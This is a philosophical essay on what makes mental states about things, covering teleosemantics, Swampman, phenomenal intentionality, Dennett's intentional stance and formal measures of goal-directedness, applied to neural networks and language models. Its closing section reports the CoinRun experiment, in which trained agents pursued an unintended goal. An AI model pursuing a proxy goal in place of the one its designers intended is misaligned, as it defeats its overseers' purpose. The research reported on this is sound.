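In the frog, the visual system is the producer, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is the consumer. Selection preserved this mechanism because it brought in food, so on Millikan's theory the visual system's state means that there is frog food at a certain place and time. If frogs can digest bees, snapping at a bee isn't a mistake, but snapping at a speck of dirt is.

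Papineau starts from the same idea but thinks the state means "flying insect" rather than "stomach filler". He recognises that catching an insect is useful only if it reaches the stomach, and that this is useful only if nutrients reach the blood. But he argues that each part of a body has a specific function, which is the most immediate thing it contributes to the larger system. The heart's function is to pump blood, although circulating oxygen also requires lungs. Similarly, the prey-catching system has performed its function once it has caught the insect, even if the stomach then fails to digest it.

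Karen Neander returns to causes, arguing that a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and that these states represent those things. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but can't detect whether something is nutritious. Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so the state means "small dark moving thing". Light on the retina also causes the state, but the state doesn't represent the light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object. On this theory, a healthy frog that snaps at moving dirt hasn't misrepresented anything. Damage to the thalamus can cause misrepresentation, as when a frog snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own legs.

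Manolo Martínez argues instead that the content is the natural kind that explains why the useful properties so often occur together. On his view, the content is something like "fly".

| Theory | What the state carries or represents | Is an edible bee a mistake? | Is a moving speck of dirt a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's condition | Everything that can set it off, joined by "or" | No | No |
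| Fodor | Probably "small dark moving thing" | No | No |
| Millikan | Frog food | No | Yes |
| Papineau | Flying insect | No | Yes |
| Neander | Small dark moving thing | No | No |
| Martínez | Fly | Yes | Yes |

Nicholas Shea combines information and use in another way. His 2018 theory applies to systems that meet three conditions. First, the system produces some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Second, selection, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. Third, the system produces the outcome using internal states that correlate with features of the world or share their structure. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, but just about meets it if it also closes them when the light changes. Shea assigns contents in much the same way as Millikan and Papineau, so he would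 presumably say that the frog's state is about food or insects.

Fodor thinks such cases show that selection can't determine content. Suppose that, where the frog evolved, all flies, and only flies, were small dark moving things. Snapping at flies was then just as useful as snapping at small dark moving things, so he sees no fact about which of the two the detector is for detecting. Neander and Millikan can each answer this, but their answers differ, and we need a reason to prefer one.

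Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with an example about an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red things and enjoy seeing them, so they climb hills at dawn to watch the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new state means that there are no snorf around. Pietroski replies that the kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among snorf, and that a kimu might not even recognise a snorf. It seems much more natural to say that the kimu are seeing something red.

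Papineau replies that this seems natural only because we imagine the kimu using their eyes for many purposes. He agrees that the state might well mean "red" if they did, but thinks "no snorf" is a reasonable reading if the state only ever keeps them away from snorf. This is plausible, but it means we can't tell what a state represents without knowing how the rest of the system uses it.

We may not need to choose. Karl Bergman thinks that the content of the frog's state is indeterminate, but that this is as harmless as vagueness and needn't extend to human beliefs. On any of the selection-based theories, the state can sometimes be wrong, so the frog can misrepresent even if we can't agree on what its state represents. These theories are less helpful with aspectual shape, because they are usually meant to explain what a state refers to, not how the state presents it.

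### Swampman

Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, particles form an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" would walk and talk like Davidson, whose friends wouldn't notice the difference. But Swampman has no history of evolution or learning. On the selected-effects account, his parts have no functions, so on standard teleosemantic theories he has no beliefs, not even the belief that there is a tree in front of him. Many people find this hard to accept.

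Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman represents nothing. A good theory can overturn a few intuitions, as happened when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish. Papineau has also suggested a different reply, that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, as chemistry describes what water is, so imaginary beings are irrelevant. On this view, if a Swampman really turned up, he would represent things and the theory would be false.

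This reply concedes a lot, because if Swampman could represent things without a history, it is hard to see how history could be what makes our own states represent. Papineau compares representations to watches. He says we could count anything portable that shows the time as a watch, even if nobody designed it, but there would be no point, because everything of that kind has a designer and we need to know what its parts are for to understand it. That is a good reason for biologists to pay attention to history, but it is weaker for machines, whose histories may be very unlike those of animals.

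Another option is to give up the historical account of functions. Bence Nanay holds that, roughly, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman's states can have content as soon as he exists.

### Whether usefulness is the same as truth

Tyler Burge objected in 2010 that teleosemantics confuses two kinds of success. A state that performs its biological function succeeds in practice, but that doesn't seem to amount to representing the world correctly, as a true belief does.

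Papineau replies that a state's own function requires truth even when falsehood does no harm. Suppose a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief hasn't performed its function, which was to guide the monkey to water in the stream. Similarly, an insect's camouflage hasn't performed its function of hiding the insect if the insect survives because its colours delight a child, whose laughter frightens off a bird.

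A harder case is a belief that is useful because it is false. Suppose most people overestimate their social standing, and this keeps them from getting discouraged. Papineau answers that such a belief has two functions, encouraging people and guiding their actions, and that only the second determines its content. That function requires truth, since someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 needs to be right about how popular she is. But the answer works only if we have a reason to choose that function besides the fact that it requires truth. Papineau's reason is that beliefs in general guide actions, but it is less clear how to apply this to a simple system whose states don't combine with desires.

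Burge also thinks that teleosemantics attributes representations to far too many things, including plants and bacteria, even though this explains nothing. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept these attributions and argue that they are useful. Peter Schulte instead restricts sensory representation to systems that can keep track of a property, such as size or colour, as conditions change. Burge uses the same ability to distinguish creatures that represent things from those that don't, so Schulte's restriction answers his objection by his own standard.

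Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raises a different problem about error. Perhaps nothing is really coloured. If so, our experiences of colour are always wrong in the same way. Theories like those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan have difficulty allowing for this, because they explain a state's content by its connection with things that have the represented property.

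A similar problem arises for thoughts about unicorns, which have never caused anything or helped anyone to survive. The usual answer is that such thoughts are built from simpler ones. If we can explain how states come to be about horses and horns, we can explain a thought about a horse with a horn. Nobody has yet shown in detail how to extend this answer to thoughts about democracy or quarks, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every naturalistic theory faces this difficulty.

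### Whether training can give functions

Causal theories assume that a purely physical system can have content without getting it from anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we built a computer that could really think, some of its parts would therefore have to have content because of purely physical facts about them. The states of a trained network can carry information in Dretske's sense, but so can those of a petrol gauge. Fodor's theory doesn't require any particular history, so a network could satisfy it, though establishing the right dependencies would be as hard in a network as in a brain.

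Theories based on selection differ about whether a network's states can have functions. Neander's 1991 definition of a physiological function refers to genes and the fitness of ancestors, and networks have neither. But Dretske, Millikan and Papineau all allow learning to create functions. They have good reason to, because people have desires that no gene was selected for, such as wanting a new iPhone.

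Is training a network enough like selection or learning to create functions? Natural selection preserves some variants and eliminates others, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network. Justin Garson argues that selection doesn't require copying, only that some things last longer than others, as some connections in the brain do. Gradient descent doesn't quite fit this description either, because it calculates which change will help without trying out rivals. But conditioning also strengthens a response gradually because of its results, so anyone who thinks conditioning can create functions needs a reason to deny that gradient descent can.

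One possible reason is that engineers choose the score. Functions can't explain original intentionality if they depend on anyone's intentions, and Papineau holds that original representation needs natural selection as a "blind" designer. He contrasts it with codes and computer languages, which people design to represent things. A trained network is somewhere in between, because engineers choose the score but usually not the inner states, much as teachers correct a child's answers while her concepts remain her own.

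A critic could reply that natural selection gave the child her ability to learn, whereas people invented gradient descent. This difference matters under the part of Millikan's theory that explains how new things get functions from the mechanisms that produce them. If a chameleon's skin turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before, the colour still has the function of matching the branch, because that is what the colour-changing mechanism is for. If all of a learner's functions come from its learning mechanism in this way, a network's functions go back to its engineers, but they needn't if learning can create functions by itself.

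Shea's theory allows functions to come from learning or design, so a network's states could have content in either case, though that content might not be original. Nanay's theory allows Swampman to have functions but seems to exclude the network, because it defines functions by an organism's fitness. A network whose random starting values happened to match those of a trained network would be a better comparison to Swampman than an exact copy of one, since the original's training explains why the copy is as it is.

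Even if training can give inner states functions, we still have to find out which ones. Training on prediction may favour different states from training on a task. If the delivery robot was rewarded for arriving undamaged, its inner state may have persisted because swerving in response to it prevented collisions. On Millikan's theory, the state would then mean something like "obstacle ahead", and swerving in an empty street would be a mistake. But if the robot was rewarded only for steering as human drivers had steered in recordings, the state may have persisted because it matched the moments when drivers swerved, which would make it much harder to argue that the state means "obstacle ahead".

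## Whether intentionality requires consciousness

None of the theories of content described so far mentions experience. On Millikan's theory, for example, a network's state could mean "obstacle ahead" even if the network experienced nothing. Many philosophers think such theories leave out consciousness, which they consider the source of all aboutness.

A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste a lemon. Phenomenal intentionality is intentionality that a state has in virtue of what it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three claims:

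- The weak claim is that some intentional states have phenomenal intentionality.
- The moderate claim is that every intentional state either has it or gets its content at least partly from states that do.
- The strong claim is that every intentional state has it.

Most defenders hold the moderate claim that all original intentionality comes from experience. On Kriegel's view in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, intentionality first appears with a certain kind of experience, whereas on causal and selection-based theories it first appears when a creature's states start to track things around it. On both accounts, it can then spread to sentences and paintings.

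Critics who appeal to consciousness to argue against machine minds need at least the moderate claim, because if only the weak claim is true, an unconscious machine could still get content from another source.

### Same experiences, different surroundings

Suppose you seem to see a series of lemons that all look the same, and you think "that's yellow" about each one. You then learn that some were hallucinations. Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, holds that all your thoughts presented their objects in the same way, because each purported to pick out a particular thing in front of you. He calls this feature directedness. It can't be a relation to a lemon, because it was present even when no lemon was. Loar accepts that what a thought refers to depends on its causal and social relations to the world, but he thinks we can find its directedness in the experience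 itself.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) extend this idea to a whole mental life. They call two creatures "phenomenal duplicates" if their experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence. Your duplicate might be a brain in a vat that gets all its signals from a computer. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. You have the experience of seeing a picture hanging crooked, and your duplicate has an experience just like it.
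2. Each experience is accurate only if there is a picture in front of whoever is having it, and the picture is crooked.
3. Your duplicate accepts what it seems to see, and accepting it feels just as it does for you. So your duplicate believes that there is a crooked picture.
4. A creature with enough beliefs like this can also wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner, or form theories about things too small to see.
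5. So you and your duplicate share a great deal of content, however different your surroundings are.

Horgan and Tienson think duplicates can differ in whom their thoughts are about. Your thoughts about Bill Clinton refer to a real man, while the brain in the vat has thoughts that purport to be about a man of that name but aren't about anyone, because it has never had any connection with such a man. Its thoughts are like the name "Zeus", which doesn't refer to anyone.

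A brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat is an awkward case for anyone who thinks that all content depends on causes or history, since it is hard to deny that things would seem some way to the brain. But Wilson (2003), in *Intentionality and Phenomenology*, objects that our intuitions about such brains already depend on our theories. Someone who denies that Swampman has beliefs will probably deny that the brain has them too. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, also find too little reason to think that experience determines what we believe about the things we perceive. Replying to a similar argument, Brie Gertler raises the possibility that content gives rise to experience, rather than the other way round.

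Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the weak claim. Experience could be enough for content without being necessary for it, just as a fire is enough to warm a room but a room can be warm without one.

### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Defenders of the view that experience is necessary argue that nothing else could make our thoughts as definite as they are. They start from Quine's example of a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and translates it as "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so the word might mean "undetached rabbit part". Quine thought that nothing speakers do could decide between these translations, because the linguist could always compensate by changing the translations of other words.

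Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic. His function "quus" gives the same results as "plus" when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. If Ava has never added a number as large as 57, none of her answers shows that she means plus rather than quus.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality use such cases in the following argument:

1. No physical fact about Ava's brain, behaviour or surroundings settles whether she is thinking about rabbits or about undetached rabbit parts. A Martian who knew all the physical facts still couldn't tell.
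2. Ava is definitely thinking about rabbits.
3. So something other than the physical facts settles what she is thinking about.
4. Only her experience could do this, because thinking that rabbits have tails isn't like thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets.

Quine would deny that there is a fact about which of the two Ava has in mind, much as Bergman denies that the frog's state has an exact content. Most of us find such a denial harder to believe about our own thoughts than about a frog's state.

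It is less clear that experience could do what the argument requires. Perhaps the two thoughts feel different only because different words run through Ava's head. Horgan and Tienson reply that someone working in a garage can think that a tool is in the cabinet without putting the thought into words. They also point out that "Visiting relatives can be boring" sounds the same but feels different depending on whether we take it to be about making visits or about relatives who visit.

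These examples make it plausible that understanding has a feel of its own. But the argument needs a difference in experience wherever there is a difference in content. Wilson deliberately thought, twice, that George Bush was president. The first thought came with sounds and images from one of Bush's speeches, but the second, after a short break, came with nothing distinctive. Defenders can allow that different experiences carry the same content, but they still have to explain how so little experience made the second thought definitely about Bush. The quus example is even harder to explain, because when Ava adds 2 and 3, nothing in her experience seems to settle what she should answer for numbers she has never considered.

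The argument also conflicts with physicalism, as Adam Pautz has pointed out. If the physical facts don't determine content but experience does, then the physical facts don't determine experience either. Physicalists therefore have a reason to reject the argument's first step and keep looking for physical facts that determine content.

Woodward thinks indeterminacy is only a symptom of a deeper problem: causal relations can't by themselves make one thing be about another. But the theory that intentionality comes from experience may face a similar problem. Walter Ott doubts that most versions of it explain how what a state is like could connect it with anything outside the mind.

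### Searle's connection principle

Searle argues for a link with consciousness from aspectual shape, one of the three marks in the working definition. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, proposes the "connection principle", on which an unconscious state can have intrinsic intentionality only if it could in principle become conscious. In a simplified form, the argument is:

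1. Every intentional state has aspectual shape. Ava's belief, for example, presents Venus as Hesperus.
2. Facts about neurons and behaviour don't determine aspectual shape. Only consciousness does.
3. So an unconscious state can have aspectual shape only through its connection with conscious states.
4. The connection is that the unconscious state is a disposition to produce conscious ones.

If Searle is right, requiring aspectual shape amounts to requiring at least potential consciousness, and the working definition is less neutral than it looks.

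Ava's belief about Hesperus passes Searle's test while she is asleep, because she can wake up and think about it. But psychologists suppose that our brains follow rules of grammar and vision that we could never become conscious of. Searle denies that the brain represents these rules. He thinks there are only neurons, which produce a pattern of behaviour that is useful to us.

Robert Van Gulick replies that Searle has built consciousness into the idea of aspectual shape. On a less demanding account, the difference between two ways of presenting Venus might be a difference in what the states do. For example, Ava's belief might make her look for the planet in the evening but not in the morning. A machine's states could differ in this way too.

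Being able to become conscious is also different from being conscious. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, argues that potential consciousness doesn't preserve aspectual shape as actual consciousness does. An unlit match isn't hot just because it can produce a flame. This is a problem for Searle because unconscious beliefs affect what people do. If Ava avoids a street because she believes it is dangerous, the way her belief presents the street seems to affect her behaviour even when she isn't thinking about it.

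### Beliefs nobody is thinking about

Mental states that seem to be about things but aren't conscious are a difficulty for the view that intentionality requires consciousness. Five minutes ago you believed that monkeys like bananas, although you probably weren't thinking about monkeys. There is nothing it is like to have such a "standing" belief. States in the dorsal stream, a brain pathway that helps guide the hand towards a cup, also seem to be about the cup's position even though we aren't aware of them. A conscious thought about democracy raises a different problem, because the experience may consist of little more than a few words and images, which may not be enough to determine what the thought is about.

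Searle holds that standing beliefs are dispositions to have conscious thoughts and get their content from those thoughts. Christopher Peacocke objects that what people are disposed to think isn't always what they believe. Someone may sincerely think that women are as capable as men but consistently treat women as less capable. We would naturally say that this person has an unconscious sexist belief, though their conscious thoughts have the opposite content. Searle's account also doesn't cover states in the dorsal stream if they can't become conscious.

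Kriegel instead explains unconscious content by interpretation. On his view, an unconscious state means whatever an ideal interpreter would take it to mean, and its content derives from that interpreter's conscious states. The ideal interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything about the world except which unconscious states have which contents. This view can account for both the sexist belief and the dorsal stream.

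But Kriegel's account also seems to imply that machines can have intentionality. If the ideal interpreter would take the delivery robot's state to mean "wall", then that state has the same kind of intentionality as your standing belief about monkeys. Critics who accept the account can still say that the robot's intentionality is derived, but they have to say this about most human beliefs too.

Others deny that such states have content. Galen Strawson writes, "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state." On this view, believing that monkeys like bananas is only being disposed to have certain conscious thoughts. Mendelovici also denies that unconscious perceptual states have genuine intentionality. Voltolini's *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental* (2024) goes further and accepts that states without experience aren't mental at all.

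Defenders of this answer can accept everything scientists have discovered about the dorsal stream. They agree that its states track objects and guide movement, and that treating them as if they represented something can be useful. But if a state can track objects and guide movement without original intentionality, a machine's state could too. We would then learn little about what a machine could do by showing that it lacked original intentionality.

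David Bourget and David Pitt suggest that some unconscious states may involve experiences we aren't aware of having. This would preserve the link between content and experience but make it much harder to check, since a person's sincere report of feeling nothing wouldn't rule out such an experience.

Many defenders reply that abstract thoughts involve richer experience than they seem to. Strawson compares two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands it. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences differ. Opponents say that images and feelings could account for the difference. Loar doesn't think that thoughts have enough experience of their own to fix their content. He holds that much of their content comes from their connections with other states, including perceptions. If so, a thought is about democracy partly because of a pattern of connections that a computer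 might also have, though Loar would say that the pattern needs links to conscious perception.

### The hieroglyph copier

*Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) argues that even a conscious language model might mean nothing by what it writes. Its example is someone who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and draws each sign on purpose, but the signs have meaning only for other people. The example is meant to show that consciousness isn't enough for meaning, whereas Searle aimed the Chinese Room at programs.

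Krzanowski distinguishes procedural intentionality, an action's directedness towards a goal, from semantic intentionality, which belongs to states that can be true or false for the system itself. The copier aims to draw the next sign, but drawing it doesn't commit the copier to any claim about the world.

The example shows less than Krzanowski concludes. The copier can see the signs and may wrongly believe that the last one is finished, so the copier has states that can be true or false. Horgan and Tienson could say that these states get their content from experience without claiming that experience gives meaning to every mark a conscious being makes. To refute them, Krzanowski would need an example of a conscious being that has no states with content.

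The example does support the narrower conclusion that evidence of consciousness in a language model wouldn't be enough to show that the model meant what it wrote. Even while the model was writing about rain, any experiences it had might have nothing to do with rain.

Krzanowski also argues that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would write fluently, so fluency doesn't prove understanding. That seems right, but it doesn't show that fluent models lack understanding. A child could learn to recite nonsense verse fluently, and it wouldn't follow that other children don't understand what they say. Krzanowski allows that a complex enough system might develop its own standards of truth, but denies that current language models have any mechanism for this.

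### Whether intentionality is a separate test

If the moderate claim is true and experiences always have content, then a system has original intentionality if and only if it is conscious. Critics who say that an optimising system has no mind because its states aren't really about anything would first have to show that the system isn't conscious, and they couldn't use a lack of intentionality as independent evidence for that.

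Tests of what a system can do may not settle whether it is conscious. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a paper about whether models can report on their own internal states, mentions the distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. A phenomenally conscious system has experiences, whereas an access conscious system can use information in reasoning, reports and decisions. The paper's results may be evidence of a form of access consciousness, but they don't directly bear on whether the models are phenomenally conscious.

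The moderate claim doesn't by itself rule out machines with original intentionality, because it leaves open what consciousness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that experience might consist in tracking the world, or in relations between internal states. If so, facts about a network's causes and organisation could be evidence that it was conscious. Defenders also usually limit the claim to intentional states that actually exist, and support it mainly with human examples, so we could accept it about people and still ask whether a new kind of machine would be an exception.

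If the moderate claim is false, a system could have original intentionality without being conscious. The delivery robot might be wrong about a wall and feel nothing when it hit it. Its mistake would then give us no reason to think it had suffered. And if pains can lack content, a creature could suffer without having beliefs.

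## Whether pursuing a goal is enough

If an unconscious system can have original intentionality, that intentionality must come from something other than experience, possibly from pursuing a goal. A mouse that heads for cheese wherever we put it seems to want the cheese, and wanting is directed at something. If wanting takes no more than this, a system that optimised well enough would have intentionality because it optimised, and critics of machine minds would be wrong to object that it "only optimises".

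### Purpose as feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose without mentioning minds. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final state in which the system has some definite relation to another object or event. They were most interested in systems that work by negative feedback, which keep receiving signals about how far they are from the goal and use them to correct their course. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship's engines is purposeful in this sense, but an ordinary clock isn't.

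The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that this makes purpose far too common. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall also ends up in a definite relation to something. Requiring feedback excludes the stone but still includes the thermostat and the float that shuts off the water in a toilet cistern. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) points out that some writers count even thermostats and guided torpedoes as agents, while others insist that they only behave as if they were. People now have much the same disagreement about language models.

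Feedback also has trouble explaining how someone can pursue a goal that doesn't exist. The torpedo's course depends on sound from the ship, but Ponce de León could get no signal from the fountain of youth because there was no such fountain. He probably compared what he saw with a description of the fountain in his head, and kept going because they didn't match. But the description then makes his journey a search for the fountain, and we still need to know how a description in someone's head comes to be about anything.

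### The intentional stance

Dennett asked what we gain when we treat something as having goals. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we work out its behaviour from its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given its situation, then predict that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants. This lets a chess player who knows nothing about circuits predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen.

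Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in a wide range of cases, and that there is nothing more to having them. Philosophers call this view interpretationism. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that beliefs still don't depend on who is doing the predicting. We could describe a picture of ten black and white stripes with some stray dots by listing every dot, but it would be much shorter to say that it has ten stripes and list the exceptions. The stripes are there whether or not anyone notices them, and somebody who missed them would need a longer description to convey the same picture.

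He thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in behaviour. A Martian might be able to calculate the movements of every particle in a suburb without ever having thought of people as having beliefs. If a woman there answers the telephone and asks her husband to bring home some wine, her neighbour can predict that within the hour a car will stop outside and a man will get out with a bottle. The Martian could predict this too, but only with an enormous calculation, and would be baffled by the neighbour's success.

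Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat, his minimal case, believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer, but he noticed that very little connects these states with temperature. If we attached the same device to a float and a pump, it would control the water level in a tank. If we gave it several ways of sensing the room and let it order fuel and close the windows when it rains, it would fit fewer other settings, and its states would be harder to interpret as being about anything but the house. Dennett saw only a difference of degree between such a device and a person.

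Dennett's account helps explain why a thermostat seems to have so little content. But his argument about patterns suggests that he was too ready to attribute beliefs to it. "It switches on below 18 degrees" is as short as any description that mentions beliefs, and it predicts the thermostat's behaviour better.

Ned Block raised a more serious objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that held a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list, which programmers had written in advance to cover every conversation of a certain length. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, so the intentional stance would predict what it said, yet almost nobody thinks it would have beliefs. The list would be too large to fit into the universe, but the example still suggests that whether a system has beliefs depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on what the behaviour is.

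### Agents, devices and changed effects

Several researchers have turned Dennett's idea into mathematics. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues treated it as a choice between two hypotheses about a system we are watching. On the "agent" hypothesis, the system nearly always picks the best action for some goal and occasionally acts at random. On the "device" hypothesis, it only follows some rule that turns inputs into outputs. By Bayes's theorem, if b is the behaviour we have seen,

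P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) P(agent) / [P(b | agent) P(agent) + P(b | device) P(device)].

Suppose we start by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely, and the behaviour has a probability of 0.02 if the system is an agent and 0.0005 if it is a device. The probability that the system is an agent is then 0.02/0.0205, or about 98 per cent. Orseau and colleagues also gave simpler goals more weight. Otherwise we could make any behaviour probable by inventing a goal complicated enough to fit it. The result always depends on how well the device hypothesis predicts the same behaviour. A thermostat follows such a simple rule that the agent hypothesis explains little that the device hypothesis doesn't.

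Kenton and colleagues proposed testing instead whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The mouse passes, but the thermostat fails because it would behave the same way even if its heater were altered to cool the room. So the test separates a system that acts because of the effects of its actions from one whose actions happen to have useful effects.

The result of the test depends on what we count as the system. The answer for a thermostat changes if we include the engineers who designed it, because they would have wired it differently if the heater had cooled the room. A trained network whose weights no longer change might fail the test even if the network and its training together would pass. A person also has to decide in advance which parts of the model describe events and which describe the mechanisms behind them. The test gives only a yes or a no.

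### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A mouse that usually goes towards cheese seems somewhat less set on it than one that always does. To capture such differences, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, put a number on how well a goal predicts behaviour. In their example, the mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes one way or the other. We calculate its score as follows:

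1. Choose a goal and express it as a utility function, U, which here is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
2. For each average level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as it can be. (A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation.) These policies are our models of creatures that pursue the goal with different amounts of skill.
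3. Pick the model that best predicts what the mouse actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with those of somebody who thinks every action is equally likely.

In symbols, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Π_U is the set of models from the second step, and the sum covers each decision D. Pa_D stands for the facts on which the decision depends, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the creature actually does. The logarithms are natural, so the score is measured in nats.

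Each model gives the mouse a probability of e^β/(e^β + e^−β) of heading for the cheese, where a larger β means the mouse pursues cheese more skilfully. If the mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8, the best model has β = log 2, which also gives 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Assigning probability 0.5 to each option would give log 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation gives the other scores here.

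| Probability of heading for the cheese | Score for the goal of getting cheese (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident. They also suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than chance. The original score has some merit as a measure of aboutness, since a fear of cheese is directed at cheese as much as a desire for it is. But it doesn't show which of these attitudes the mouse has.

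The maximum score grows with the number of choices. One choice between two options can give at most log 2, or 0.69, and ten such choices can give 6.9. So a higher score may only mean that we observed the system make more choices. MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small simulated world with a cliff, a goal and wind that sometimes blew the agent off course. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, the score of the best policy for that goal fell too, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

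They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. This prevents us from concluding that a man in London is controlling the weather in Peru. But Ponce de León also scores zero, however single-mindedly he searched, because nothing he did could make him more likely to find a fountain that didn't exist. The measure could handle goals involving things that don't exist if we calculated his score for the world as he believed it to be, but we would first need to know what he believed.

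### Descriptions that fit anything

In McGregor and colleagues' framework, a system receives a sensor value and produces an action at each step, perhaps with some randomness. To describe it in terms of goals and beliefs, we imagine an environment, which stands for what the system believes about its surroundings, and a success signal, which stands for its goal. The imagined environment can differ from the real one. The description is permissible if the system's behaviour is optimal in the imagined environment, meaning that no other behaviour would make the success signal more likely to occur at least once.

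McGregor and colleagues then prove that every system has a permissible description. This is easy to see if we allow trivial descriptions, such as one where the system succeeds whatever it does. All behaviour is then optimal, so even a rock pursues the goal optimally. We might instead require a description on which the system's actual behaviour is the *only* optimal behaviour. They show that such a description exists for exactly those systems that involve no randomness. But a rock still qualifies, since it reliably does nothing and we can imagine an environment that rewards only doing nothing.

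So behaving in a way that makes sense given some goal and beliefs can't be enough for intentionality. McGregor and colleagues don't claim it is. They study what it means for a system to behave as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent needs something more.

Interpretationists can reply that we should attribute a goal to a system only if doing so gives a shorter description of its behaviour or predicts more. "The rock wants to stay where it is" is no shorter than "the rock stays where it is" and predicts nothing further. Orseau and colleagues guard against such descriptions by giving complicated goals less weight, and MacDermott and colleagues by choosing goals that concern something other than the system's own actions. Otherwise, any system without randomness would get the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore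 think we would learn little from measuring how far a language model pursues the goal of producing the text it produces.

These replies deal with the rock, but another result of the theory is harder to answer. Suppose a permissible description fits a system now, and the system then acts and receives new information. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always go on describing it as a good Bayesian reasoner, provided we treat it as taking into account that it hasn't yet succeeded, even though it can't observe whether it has, and even if it has. On this description, a robot that had already done its job would falsely believe that it hadn't. They also show that there is always another permissible description on which the beliefs change in the ordinary way, without that assumption. The robot behaves the same on both descriptions, so we couldn't tell from its behaviour alone whether it was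 making a mistake.

### Cheese or yellow

Suppose the cheese in the mouse's world always lies on a yellow square, and no other square is yellow. Any policy then gets the mouse to the cheese exactly as often as to a yellow square, so the two goals have the same models and the same score. The score therefore doesn't capture aspectual shape, because we can't tell from it whether the mouse is after cheese or yellow.

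The obvious remedy is to separate the cheese from the yellow square and see where the mouse goes, but we have to do it in the right way. Imagine a mouse that always heads for the cheese, wherever it is:

| Arrangement | Score for cheese | Score for yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always on the yellow square | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Cheese always on the opposite side from the yellow square | 0.69 | 0.69 |
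| Cheese and yellow square placed independently | 0.69 | 0 |

When the cheese and the yellow square are always on opposite sides, a mouse that seeks cheese also avoids yellow, so the score doesn't favour either description. The repaired score would be −0.69 for yellow. When we place the cheese and the square independently, the mouse ends up on yellow half the time, so the goal of reaching yellow doesn't help predict where it goes.

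In 2022 Lauro Langosco Di Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment of this sort on agents trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. Someone who had watched only the training would have had no reason to describe their goal as "get to the end" rather than "get the coin". The experiment showed in a real system the problem that Hubinger and colleagues had illustrated with an imaginary agent and red doors.

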